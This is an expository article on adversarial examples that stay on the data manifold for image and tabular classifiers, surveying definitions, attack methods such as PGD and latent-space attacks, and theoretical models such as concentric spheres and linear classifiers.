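# Adversarial Examples That Stay on the Data Manifold: Semantic and Distribution-Consistent Attacks on Image and Tabular Classifiers

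## What it means for an adversarial example to look like real data

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "stop sign". A tabular classifier does the same for a row of data, such as a loan application, which it labels "will repay" or "will default". Developers fit a model to many labelled examples, rather than writing the rules by hand, and then apply it to new inputs. The model is usually a neural network for images and often a collection of decision trees for tables.

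An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or chosen to make a classifier mislabel it, even though its true class is clear. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a change too faint to see could switch a network's answer on a test image. The standard illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses, is a pair of panda pictures that look identical, though the network labels only one of them correctly. The problem predates modern neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces it to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004.

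Most research on adversarial examples limits how far the attacker may change the input. A smaller body of work drops that limit and requires that the result could pass for real data: a photograph a person would accept, a table row that could occur, or a dataset whose statistics have not changed. Researchers define this differently, and an input can meet one definition while failing another.

### Small changes and how attackers find them

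To a computer an image is a list of numbers, one per pixel (three per pixel in colour), here scaled from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness. Write $x$ for that list, $y$ for its true class and $f$ for the classifier. A norm-bounded attack looks for a change $\delta$ such that

$$f(x+\delta)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon .$$

The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change, and $p$ determines how it is measured. With $p=\infty$ it is the largest change to any single pixel value, with $p=2$ it is the ordinary straight-line distance, and with $p=0$ it is the number of pixels changed. On CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is $\epsilon=8/255$ with $p=\infty$, which is eight steps on the 256-step scale of a digital image. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images on which no attack within the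 limit succeeds. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% robust accuracy for a standard network, meaning one trained only on clean data and without any defence.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation, based on linear models, of why tiny changes to an input can greatly change a model's output. A linear model multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. The effect grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than $\epsilon$. The paper's fast gradient sign method applies this idea to neural networks. It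 computes the gradient of the loss (a number that measures how wrong the output is) with respect to every pixel, then takes one step that moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats that step. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each round computes

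$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\alpha$ is a small step size and $S$ is the set of allowed changes. The projection $\Pi$ moves the image back into the allowed set whenever a step takes it outside. The attack usually starts from a random point near the original and runs for tens of steps.

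The same paper turned the attack into a defence. Adversarial training generates such examples during training and fits the network to them, which amounts to solving

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization, while the developer solves the outer minimization. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest PGD attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) for the 8/255 limit reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack, a tougher set of four attacks. Its accuracy on clean images is 93.6%, about six points below that of the best undefended model. This protection applies only to changes within $S$. Repainting a wall or thickening a pen stroke falls outside $S$, and the training objective doesn't account for such changes.

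Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can compute the gradients that PGD needs. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A black-box attacker can also use transfer, which means building a substitute model, attacking it, and trying the results on the real target. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it will face, and NIST treats such attacks as the proper test of any new defence.

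### The data manifold

A handwritten "5" from MNIST, a collection of white digits on black, is 28 pixels by 28, which makes it a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Almost every point in that space looks like television static. Points that look like digits are rare, but gradually slanting a "5", stretching it or lengthening its top bar produces other "5"s, and every image along the way is also a "5". According to the manifold hypothesis, real data in general lie on or near a thin, low-dimensional set within the space of all possible inputs. This set is called the data manifold.

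Raising a hundred corner pixels of the "5" from 0 to 0.02 makes a change nobody would notice. But those pixels are always exactly black in the clean data, so the new image has probability zero and is off the manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) uses constant background pixels to make the same argument. Thickening the pen stroke, so that sixty pixels along its edge go from black to white, makes a visible change, but the image stays on the manifold because some people write with thick pens. The straight-line distance from the original is 0.2 for the first change and about 7.7 for the second, so a norm limit between the two would accept only the off-manifold image.

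An off-manifold adversarial example is a misclassified input that has been moved off the data manifold, typically by adding faint noise that real data do not contain. An on-manifold adversarial example is a misclassified input that lies on the manifold and still belongs to its original class. Semantic attacks, which change meaningful properties such as colour, texture or pose, are meant to produce on-manifold examples but do not always do so.

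The data manifold has far fewer dimensions than the pixel space. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, but Salvatore and colleagues estimated from distances between neighbouring images that the photographs of one class vary in only about 20 independent ways. They then started from random noise and altered it until a standard network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. For these images, the same method gave an estimate of 500 or more. A cruder measure, which counts the directions that carry substantial variance, gave about 3,060, compared with about 10 for the photographs. The network therefore gives confident answers across a vast region that contains no photographs. An attacker with a small pixel budget can enter that region in thousands of directions, while an attacker who must stay on the manifold has far fewer directions available.

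We can say exactly which changes to the corners of an MNIST image leave the manifold, but nobody can write down the manifold of photographs. Researchers instead approximate it with a generative model, a program that learns from examples to produce new data of the same kind.

### Generative models and latent space

A variational autoencoder has two networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that code. Training penalises poor reconstructions and codes that stray from a standard bell curve. The second penalty makes it possible to draw a code at random from the bell curve and decode it into a plausible new image. The codes can be very short. Stutz and colleagues use ten numbers for a handwritten character.

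A generative adversarial network, or GAN, also has two networks, but trains them against each other so that both improve. The generator turns a code made of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones. A basic GAN has no encoder, so editing an existing photograph first requires searching for a code that reproduces it. Some GANs also take a class label, so the user can request an image of a "5". *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) searched the codes of such a GAN for images that fool a classifier.

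A diffusion model is trained to remove noise that developers add to real images in many small steps. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up step by step, often guided by a text description. An attacker can alter the starting noise, the steps in between, or the numerical form of the text. *VENOM* (2025) describes attacks of each kind and attributes the move away from GANs to their poor image quality and low success on large collections such as ImageNet, which contains photographs in a thousand classes.

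The space of codes is the latent space. A small random step in pixel space adds static, whereas a small step in a good latent space gives a different but plausible output, perhaps with a bolder stroke or a shorter tail. This allows an attacker to reuse the machinery of PGD almost unchanged. Stutz and colleagues encode an image as $z$ and look for a shift $\zeta$ of the code:

$$\max_\zeta\; L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta .$$

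These attacks limit how far the latent code can change, but the pixels can change as much as the decoder allows. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) therefore count such attacks as unrestricted, even though the formula contains a norm.

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) distinguishes the data manifold from the generator manifold, which is the set of things a generator can produce and is "hopefully similar" to the data manifold. A latent-space attack guarantees only that its examples lie on the generator manifold, so they can fall outside the data manifold. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that some outputs of their own learned models, such as a misshapen "A", are strictly speaking not on the true manifold.

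### Four readings of "plausible"

**The true class under the real distribution.** Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example for an image $x$ with label $y$ as an altered version $\tilde{x}$ such that

$$f(\tilde{x})\neq y \quad\text{but}\quad p(y\mid\tilde{x})>p(y'\mid\tilde{x})\;\text{ for every other class } y'.$$

The probabilities describe the process that produces the data, not any model. The condition holds when $y$ is the most common class among all cases in which that process produces exactly this image, but the classifier predicts a different class. This is meaningful only where the data distribution puts some probability, so the condition applies only on the data manifold. Outside artificial datasets nobody knows $p$, so nobody can check the condition directly.

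**People accept it and label it.** Song and colleagues replace the unknown distribution with human judgement. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of images that look realistic to people and $o(x)$ the label people give. An unrestricted adversarial example is then any member of

$$\{x\in\mathcal{O} \mid o(x)\neq f(x)\}.$$

The formula includes no original image and no distance. It is still in use, and *VENOM* adopts it with the same symbols. The definition is broad enough to cover an unmodified photograph that the classifier gets wrong. As Song and colleagues point out, it also covers every norm-bounded example that people still read correctly, so it does not require an input to lie on the manifold. For example, people call the image with the faintly grey corners a "5", but it cannot occur under the MNIST distribution. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance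 and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, state more generally that people agree on labels for many inputs that have zero probability under the data distribution, partly because dataset builders clean and standardise what they collect.

Fazlija and colleagues tighten the human test for altered images. An altered image passes if the classifier labeled the original correctly but gets the altered version wrong, people give both versions the same label, and people's average rating of how modified the altered image looks stays within a fixed tolerance of their rating for real images from the same source. Many ImageNet pictures are old, with low resolution and odd lighting, so present-day viewers might judge them unnatural even though they are real. Comparing altered images with real ones from the same source, instead of with an ideal of photographic quality, accounts for this.

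**A record obeys its domain's rules and is likely given its label.** Human judgement is little help with tabular data, since hardly anyone can tell by looking at a row whether an applicant will default. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (Mathov, Levy and colleagues, 2020) instead sets two conditions for the altered record $x^*$. It must be consistent, which means $P(X=x^*\mid y)>\epsilon$ for some small threshold $\epsilon$. This rules out impossible values, such as a fractional number of children, and impossible combinations of valid values, such as a year of birth later than the year of death. The record must also be feasible, which means that fields an attacker cannot change in real life, such as a patient's blood type, keep their values.

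A record can be consistent with one label and still be more likely to have another. Suppose equal numbers of people repay and default, and a record appears once in 1,000 among those who repay and four times in 1,000 among those who default. With a threshold of one in 2,000, the record is consistent with "repays". Yet four out of five people with that record default, so predicting "defaults" is not a mistake, and the definition of Stutz and colleagues excludes the case. Conversely, the record of a 95-year-old first-year student may fall below any reasonable threshold even though its class is clear. Feasibility is separate from both likelihood and class, because an attacker cannot change a person's blood type even if the resulting record would be ordinary.

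**A batch keeps its statistics.** Someone monitoring a classifier may check only whether today's batch of inputs resembles last month's, without looking at individual inputs. *Shapes are not enough* (2026), which comes from high-energy physics, presents an attack for this situation that alters the inputs in a batch while keeping each feature's distribution and the correlations between features nearly fixed. The attack is distribution-consistent in a collective sense, since the requirement applies to the batch rather than to each input.

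A batch of examples can closely match the statistics of real data even if some of its members are impossible. For example, a table might list the years of birth and death of 10,000 people. If an attacker swaps the years of death of two of them, one who lived from 1820 to 1890 and one who lived from 1950 to 2020, the first now dies at 200 and the second dies 60 years before being born. Each column still contains the same values, and changing two rows in 10,000 barely moves the correlation. An attack can also shift the statistics of a batch while leaving every member plausible. If an attacker thickens the strokes of every digit in a batch, each digit could have come from a thick pen, but the average brightness of the batch rises, and a simple comparison with clean data will show the change.

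### The "5" that drifts into a "6"

Three of these readings involve a class label, which attackers used to preserve by limiting the norm of the perturbation. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* assumed that a small perturbation cannot change what an object is. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes the norm limit as the accepted way to preserve an image's meaning. Without the limit, the attacker needs another way to ensure that the altered input keeps its true class, because otherwise the classifier's new answer is not an error.

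Stutz and colleagues illustrate the danger with a "5" and a "6". Suppose the lower bowl of a "5" slowly closes over a series of images until the digit is a "6". Every image could have been handwritten, so the whole series lies on the manifold. The true class changes at some point in the series, but the classifier's answer may change at a different point. If the classifier switches early, the images between the two points are real on-manifold adversarial examples, because they are still fives but the classifier labels them "6". If it switches late, those images are sixes that it still labels "5". Tramèr and colleagues call this opposite error an invariance adversarial example when the change to the image is within a norm limit.

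An attack program can compute where the classifier switches from "5" to "6", but not where the image itself becomes a "6". The loss for the label "5" can also keep rising as the image moves deeper among the sixes, so a program that maximises this loss without constraint may well go past the misclassified images that still show a "5" and return a good "6" that the classifier has labelled correctly.

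Limiting the size of a change does not guarantee that an image keeps its original class. Tramèr and colleagues turned a "3" into a "5" by changing 20 pixels. They also tested an MNIST model that was mathematically guaranteed to keep the same answer on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On digits they had altered by hand within that limit to look like another class, the model's answers matched people's only 12% of the time. For photographs, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that a very robust network got wrong under attack at the usual 8/255 limit. Three people and the language model GPT-4 labelled them, and by the paper's criterion 727 no longer recognisably showed their original class. In 39% of those, most of the human raters made the same wrong choice as the network. The exact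 share should be treated with caution, because the three people belonged to the research team and some of the pictures were hard to read before the attack. Still, every rater's accuracy was at least 21 percentage points lower on the attacked versions than on the clean ones.

A better distance measure than the norm would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfect one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. If a distance always placed inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes, one could label any new input correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

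The remaining options are to ask people what an image shows or to trust the generator to produce the requested class. Song and colleagues had five paid online workers label each image, with an option for "not a digit", and used the majority label. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generative model for each class, so the model for "5" was trained only on fives. That makes a drift into "6" less likely, but the training data includes sloppy fives, and a shape that some people write for "5" may be one that more people write for "6". The loan applicant example has the same problem. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) restates Song and colleagues' definition without the human judge. It defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that a generator produces for class $y$ and that the classifier does not label $y$. If the attacker requests a "5",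 the generator draws a "6", and the classifier answers "6", this counts as a successful attack. The attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong, then includes the generator's mistakes as well as the classifier's.

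## Mathematical models in which the data manifold is known exactly

An attack that moves a real image along the data manifold may change the image's true class without anyone noticing. Researchers can avoid this problem by using synthetic data, defined by a formula that specifies which points lie on the manifold and which class each point belongs to. An attack can then stay exactly on the manifold, and every misclassification it finds is a real error. However, these formulas describe spheres, boxes and Gaussian distributions, which may have little in common with photographs or loan applications.

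### Two concentric spheres

The best-known model of this kind comes from *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. The two classes are the surfaces of concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3, and the points are spread evenly over each surface. A classifier can tell the classes apart using only a point's distance from the centre.

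The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it then classified 20 million new points without error. They attacked it with PGD, modified so that the projection after every step rescales the point to its original distance from the centre. This keeps the point on its own sphere, so it stays on the manifold and keeps its class. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. The network therefore had on-manifold adversarial examples close to typical points, even though its error rate was too low to measure.

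When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors, although this doesn't prove that none exist.

A simpler network helps to explain how such errors arise. It squares its hidden values and adds them up, so its output has the form

$$\hat y(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i z_i^2-1,$$

where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input. The boundary between the two answers is an ellipsoid, and it separates the spheres perfectly if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2\approx0.59$ and 1. With unlimited fresh training data, the network reached such a solution. With a million training points, more than 300 of the 500 coefficients fell outside the range, yet the estimated error rate was $10^{-11}$ or lower. A random point has a small component along every axis, so the coefficients that are too large and those that are too small cancel out. An attacker can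 move the point towards the axes where the coefficients are wrong in the same direction. The researchers also started the network from a perfect solution and continued training. The average loss fell, but adversarial examples reappeared after 1,000 steps, because the average loss gives almost no weight to such rare points.

### Why rare errors are close to almost every point

Gilmer and colleagues proved that the spheres themselves force errors to be close, whatever the network. Let $E$ be the set of points on the inner sphere that a model gets wrong, $p\ge 0.5$ the model's accuracy there, and $d(E)$ the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. Then

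$$d(E)\le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a fraction $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies. At 99% accuracy it is 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the bound scales as $2.33/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.10, on a sphere of radius 1.

The first of the proof's two steps uses a known geometric inequality. Among sets that cover a given share of a sphere, the one farthest on average from the other points is a cap, meaning everything above a certain height. A defender who must accept 1% error would therefore keep the errors as far as possible from typical points by gathering them all around one pole.

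The second step is to calculate how far that cap extends from the pole. On a unit sphere in $n$ dimensions, the height of a random point roughly follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.045 for $n=500$. The top 1% of points starts 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, at a height of 0.10. Since the pole is at height 1, a cap containing only 1% of the points stretches almost to the equator. Nearly all the other points are also near the equator, and a typical one is only about 0.10 from the cap's edge. On a circle, the worst 1% can be a single arc of 3.6 degrees, and most points are far from it.

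Reducing the error rate does little to increase the distance to the nearest error. At one error in a million, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 4.75 and the bound is about 0.21, so making 10,000 times fewer errors only doubles the bound. Gilmer and colleagues checked this on 60 networks of three designs. Whenever a network made enough errors to measure its error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the largest the theorem allows, so training had not placed the errors much closer than the error rate required.

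For the spheres, this means that a developer can make the model more robust only by making it more accurate. It also means that a detector that looks for signs of tampering would fail, because nothing distinguishes adversarial examples from ordinary errors, most of which also lie close to points that the model gets right.

### Data that do not fill the sphere

The assumption least likely to hold for photographs or tables is that the data spread evenly in all 500 dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues tested how much this assumption matters by looking for a set of images that contains 1% of the MNIST digits and is as far as possible from the rest. They chose the images at the far end of the direction in which digits vary most, and the average distance to this set was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with 0.7% error, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3, so the geometry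 of MNIST doesn't force errors to be as close as they are in practice. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a higher error rate, 1.4%, but an estimated distance of 5.0. These distances are for any change to the pixels, so the nearest errors may well be off the manifold.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, show what the data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. If a classifier keeps its error at or below $\delta$ even when an attacker can move every input by $\epsilon$, then for at least one class, a share $1-\delta$ of the data must fit into a region whose volume is at most $Ce^{-n\epsilon}$, which shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions $n$. A robust classifier exists if the data is concentrated in this way and the regions for different classes are well separated. Concentration alone isn't enough, because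 two classes could occupy the same region. The theorem gives no general method for finding the classifier.

Their example again uses a sphere. One class consists of points whose distances from a fixed point $P$ are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. A hyperplane separates the two classes. An attacker who can move points by 0.01 succeeds on 10% of the small class and on practically none of the large one, since almost all of a high-dimensional sphere is far from $P$.

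Real images appear to be tightly packed in this sense. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, fitted a box around the images of each class and wrote its volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. They made many of the images by flipping, rotating and cropping others, so the exact values are rough. A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues extends the argument from the spheres to classifiers that make no errors, but it needs a limit on how densely a class can be packed. With volumes as small as those measured, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

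Attacks still became easier as images grew. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues took the most robust model at each resolution and measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of images. From 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for food photographs and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures. These ordinary pixel attacks didn't have to stay on the manifold, so the result concerns off-manifold failure. The deep learning theory textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly judges that the sphere argument probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

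### Dimensions that the data do not use

In the sphere model, the data use every dimension except one, the distance from the centre. Photographs leave most of their dimensions unused, and Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, examined what this does to a trained network. They start with a signal $x$ in $d$ dimensions that forms $k$ clusters, each with one of two labels. The network sees a version of it in a larger space of $D$ dimensions:

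$$\tilde x = Mx+\zeta^{(r)}+\omega .$$

The matrix $M$ places the signal in the larger space without changing any distances, $\zeta^{(r)}$ is a random shift shared by all points in cluster $r$, and $\omega$ is a small noise term. The dimension gap is $g=D-d$.

The theorem assumes that the cluster centres are nearly orthogonal and that points lie close to their centres. The classifier is a network with one hidden layer, trained on clean data until its weights converge to the solution that a known theorem predicts. Under these assumptions, the network correctly labels new points from the clusters with a probability that approaches 1 as $D$ grows.

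The same network is easy to fool, because part of each weight vector points out of the manifold. The signal never varies in those directions, but each cluster has its own fixed offset there, and the network uses the offset as a clue to the label. On clean data this does no harm. An attacker, however, can change the offset and leave the signal as it was. Haldar and colleagues proved that attacks of the following sizes are enough, with high probability:

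$$\|z_\perp\|_\infty=O\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{2\log(2g)}}{c\,g\,\tau}\right),\qquad \|z_\parallel\|_2=O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{c^2k(2+\tau^2)}}\right).$$

The attack $z_\perp$ leaves the manifold, and $z_\parallel$ moves along it. Here $\tau$ is the typical size of the cluster shift in one coordinate, and $c$ is the share of clusters that belong to the smaller class. If $\tau^2$ is about $d/D$, the bound on $z_\perp$ falls roughly as $\sqrt{d\log(2g)/g}$. Raising the gap $g$ from 1,000 to 100,000 then makes the per-coordinate change that suffices for the attack about eight times smaller. The bound on $z_\parallel$ does not shrink in this way.

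The difference depends on the norm. Measured as straight-line distance, the off-manifold attack levels off at a size comparable to the on-manifold one, and only its largest single change goes to zero. It makes a tiny change to each of many coordinates, like faint noise in a photograph. The formulas are also upper bounds, so they can't rule out small attacks along the manifold. However, simulations with $d$ fixed at 100 and $D$ increasing support the contrast, because unrestricted attacks moved less and less along the manifold.

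Haldar and colleagues call $z_\parallel$ an on-manifold attack. It moves a point away from the centres of its own class and towards those of the other, and they expect it to fool even a perfect judge because it crosses the true boundary. It therefore does not meet Stutz and colleagues' definition of an on-manifold adversarial example, which requires the true class to stay the same. The theorem explains off-manifold adversarial examples but does not establish whether label-preserving ones exist on the manifold.

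Two image experiments agree with this. A grey border around MNIST digits adds dimensions but no information, and wider borders made networks easier to fool. Haldar and colleagues raised the resolution of ImageNet pictures of dogs and churches from 64 by 64 to 320 by 320 pixels. This increased the number of input values per picture from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of the data's own dimension rose only from 29 to 31. Networks trained on the larger pictures were also more vulnerable.

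For photographs, the least realistic assumption is that every cluster is a flat patch and that all the patches extend in the same $d$ directions. The directions in which a picture of a dog can change and still look real surely differ from those for a church. For tables, the problem is the size of the gap. A loan file with 20 columns has a gap of less than 20, so a theorem about very large gaps is of little use.

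This explanation may also account for why adversarial training works. Adversarial training surrounds each training point with altered copies in all $D$ directions, which fills the gap but requires far more data. In practice the gap doesn't close completely. Salvatore and colleagues found that even the most robust networks assign a class to regions with about 150 dimensions or more.

### Classes that overlap along the manifold

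Attempts to remove unused dimensions have done little to make networks more robust, which suggests that those dimensions are not the whole problem. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, which they illustrate with birds and insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most birds from most insects, but the largest insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. Where wing lengths overlap, a classifier must rely on whether the animal has a beak.

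The paper redefines the manifold to fit this example, treating features that vary a lot, such as wing length, as on-manifold directions and features that vary little, such as the beak, as off-manifold directions. In the mathematical model, each class is uniformly distributed over a box, and the boxes overlap in the high-variance features but not in the low-variance ones. The classifier is either linear or a two-layer network with no nonlinearity between its layers.

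The best solution for such data leaves a wide margin around both classes, but ordinary training approaches it slowly. Gradient descent uses one step size for all directions, and it must be small enough for the steepest, which are the high-variance ones. Let $\sigma_\parallel$ and $\sigma_\perp$ be the spread of the data along and off the manifold. To bring the weights within $\delta$ of their best values, training needs a number of steps on the order of

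$$T_\parallel=\Omega\!\left(\log\tfrac1\delta\right),\qquad T_\perp=\Omega\!\left(\Big(\tfrac{\sigma_\parallel}{\sigma_\perp}\Big)^{2}\log\tfrac1\delta\right),$$

leaving out the dependence on the starting point. If wing length varies 100 times as much as the beak feature, the weight on the beak takes about 10,000 times as long to learn.

This delay matters only when the classes overlap. If wing length alone separated birds from insects, the network could ignore beaks and would soon have a robust boundary. With an overlap of $\nu$, the loss quickly falls to the order of $\nu\log2$ and then improves slowly. A developer sees the low loss and high accuracy and stops training. At that point the boundary separates the real animals but runs close to some of them in the beak direction, so a small change to that feature changes the predicted class. The altered input is off the manifold because no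 animal has a fifth of a beak. Overlap along the manifold thus causes errors off it, and the theorems do not cover errors on real animals.

The theory predicts that much longer training makes a standard network more robust. Haldar and colleagues trained a network on clean MNIST digits for up to 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), using an optimiser that adjusts its step size in each direction. The network reached about 80% accuracy under PGD with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, compared with the 3.5% that Mądry and colleagues reported for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs with a conventional optimiser gave about 60% accuracy at the usual 8/255 limit on pixel changes.

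These figures probably overstate the gain, because the main experiments used only PGD as an attack. When a network's loss is almost zero, its gradients can be too, and PGD can then stall even when an adversarial example is close by. The improvement also disappeared when the networks included batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals between layers and is standard in modern image networks.

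A low-variance feature that separates the classes perfectly is hard to imagine in photographs but more plausible in tables, where a single yes-or-no column can determine the class. However, developers often rescale columns to a similar spread before training a neural network, which removes much of the difference in variance that slows learning. Decision trees don't learn feature weights by gradient descent, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

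### Attacks that must leave the true label unchanged

In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) define attacks so that they preserve the true label. In their model, the true label depends on a score, a weighted sum of the inputs with weights $w_\star$. The classifier learns its own weights $\hat w$ from a limited number of examples. They call an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's answer but leaves the true score unchanged.

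For a linear score, this means that the change must be at right angles to $w_\star$. The attacker can use only the part of $\hat w$ that is also at right angles to $w_\star$, written $\hat w_\perp$. This part is the classifier's mistake about the rule. With straight-line distance, a consistent attack of size $\varepsilon$ exists for an input $x$ exactly when

$$\varepsilon\,\|\hat w_\perp\|_2\ \ge\ |\langle\hat w,x\rangle| .$$

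If the attacker may also change the true score, the full length $\|\hat w\|_2$ replaces $\|\hat w_\perp\|_2$. A consistent attack must be larger the closer the classifier is to the true rule, whereas the size of an unrestricted attack does not depend on how closely the two agree.

If the inputs follow a bell curve that is equally wide in all $d$ directions and have a typical length of 1, the share of inputs with a consistent attack is

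$$2\Phi\big(\varepsilon\sqrt d\,\sin\theta\big)-1,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the learned and the true weights. Suppose the true rule has no randomness and the classifier has 1% error, which corresponds to an angle of 1.8 degrees. In 500 dimensions, an attack of size 0.10 then exists for about 6% of inputs. With 150,528 inputs, as in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the share is 78%.

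The two models place different limits on the attacker, which is why the 6% figure seems to conflict with the result for the spheres, where 1% error put a mistake within about 0.10 of a typical point. On the spheres, a point can move anywhere within its class, whereas in the linear model a consistent attack may not move it closer to the true boundary. If the linear model required only that the input stay on the correct side of that boundary, an attack of size 0.10 would exist for about 95% of inputs. Most of the altered inputs would be borderline cases, like a "5" that has almost become a "6". Vilucchio and colleagues therefore describe their measure as a lower bound on vulnerability to label-preserving attacks.

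More training data shrinks the angle, but with a finite number of examples, even the best possible estimate of the weights remains slightly off unless the true weights have special structure, such as taking only a few possible values. Because of this remaining error, some consistent attacks always exist in this model. They are most common when the classifier's weights are wrong along directions in which the data vary little, as in the beak example.

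The basic model has no thin manifold, since a bell curve gives every point some probability, but a second version adds one. In this version, the true label depends on a hidden code $z$, and the classifier sees $x=Fz+u$, where $F$ is a fixed matrix and $u$ is noise. An attacker who changes the code can reach only inputs that the process could have produced, as in the latent-space attacks of Stutz and colleagues. Consistent attacks exist here too, under a similar exact condition. This attacker cannot exploit any part of the classifier's weights that no change of the code can reach, but an attacker on the raw inputs could. Of the models discussed here, this one comes closest to a proof that on-manifold adversarial examples exist in the strict sense, with the true label intact and the manifold much thinner than the input space.

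Making a model larger can help or hurt its robustness to such attacks. As the number of features grew over a moderate range, the total error under consistent attack fell, but the share of inputs that the model got wrong only because of the attack stayed level or rose slightly. The theory predicts that both trends reverse when the number of features is extremely large.

The linear rule is the weakest assumption for photographs, because no weighted sum of pixels determines whether a picture shows a dog, and a linear map from a short code can't generate a picture of one. A linear score is more realistic for tables, where lenders have long used points-based scorecards. For tables, the bell curve is the less realistic assumption, since many columns hold categories, whole numbers or values that depend on other columns.

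## Measurements on real images with an estimated manifold

A formula determines which points lie on the manifold for spheres, boxes and Gaussian data, but researchers have to estimate the manifold of photographs from examples. They have used learned generators, flat patches fitted around single images, and the directions in which the images of a class vary most. The choice of method affects the results. One study found that an attack along the manifold must move an image roughly four to six times as far as an ordinary attack, while another concluded that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones.

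### Letters with a known generator

Stutz and colleagues built FONTS, a dataset that looks more like real data than two spheres do but still has a known manifold. It contains the letters "A" to "J" in 1,000 fonts, drawn at 28 by 28 pixels. A program shifts, slants, resizes and rotates each letter by random amounts, so the letter, the font and six numbers (two for position, two for slant, one for size and one for rotation) determine the whole image. The program is differentiable, so an attacker can compute how the classifier's loss changes with each of the six numbers. PGD on these numbers produces only images that the program could have drawn, and the letter stays the same.

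They also attacked classifiers for three collections of real images: EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and CelebA (celebrity faces, which the classifier sorted into male and female). They used their class-specific generators, each a combination of a variational autoencoder and a GAN. The latent-space attack could change each number in the code by at most $\eta = 0.3$ and kept it between −2 and 2, the range containing most of the codes used to train the decoder.

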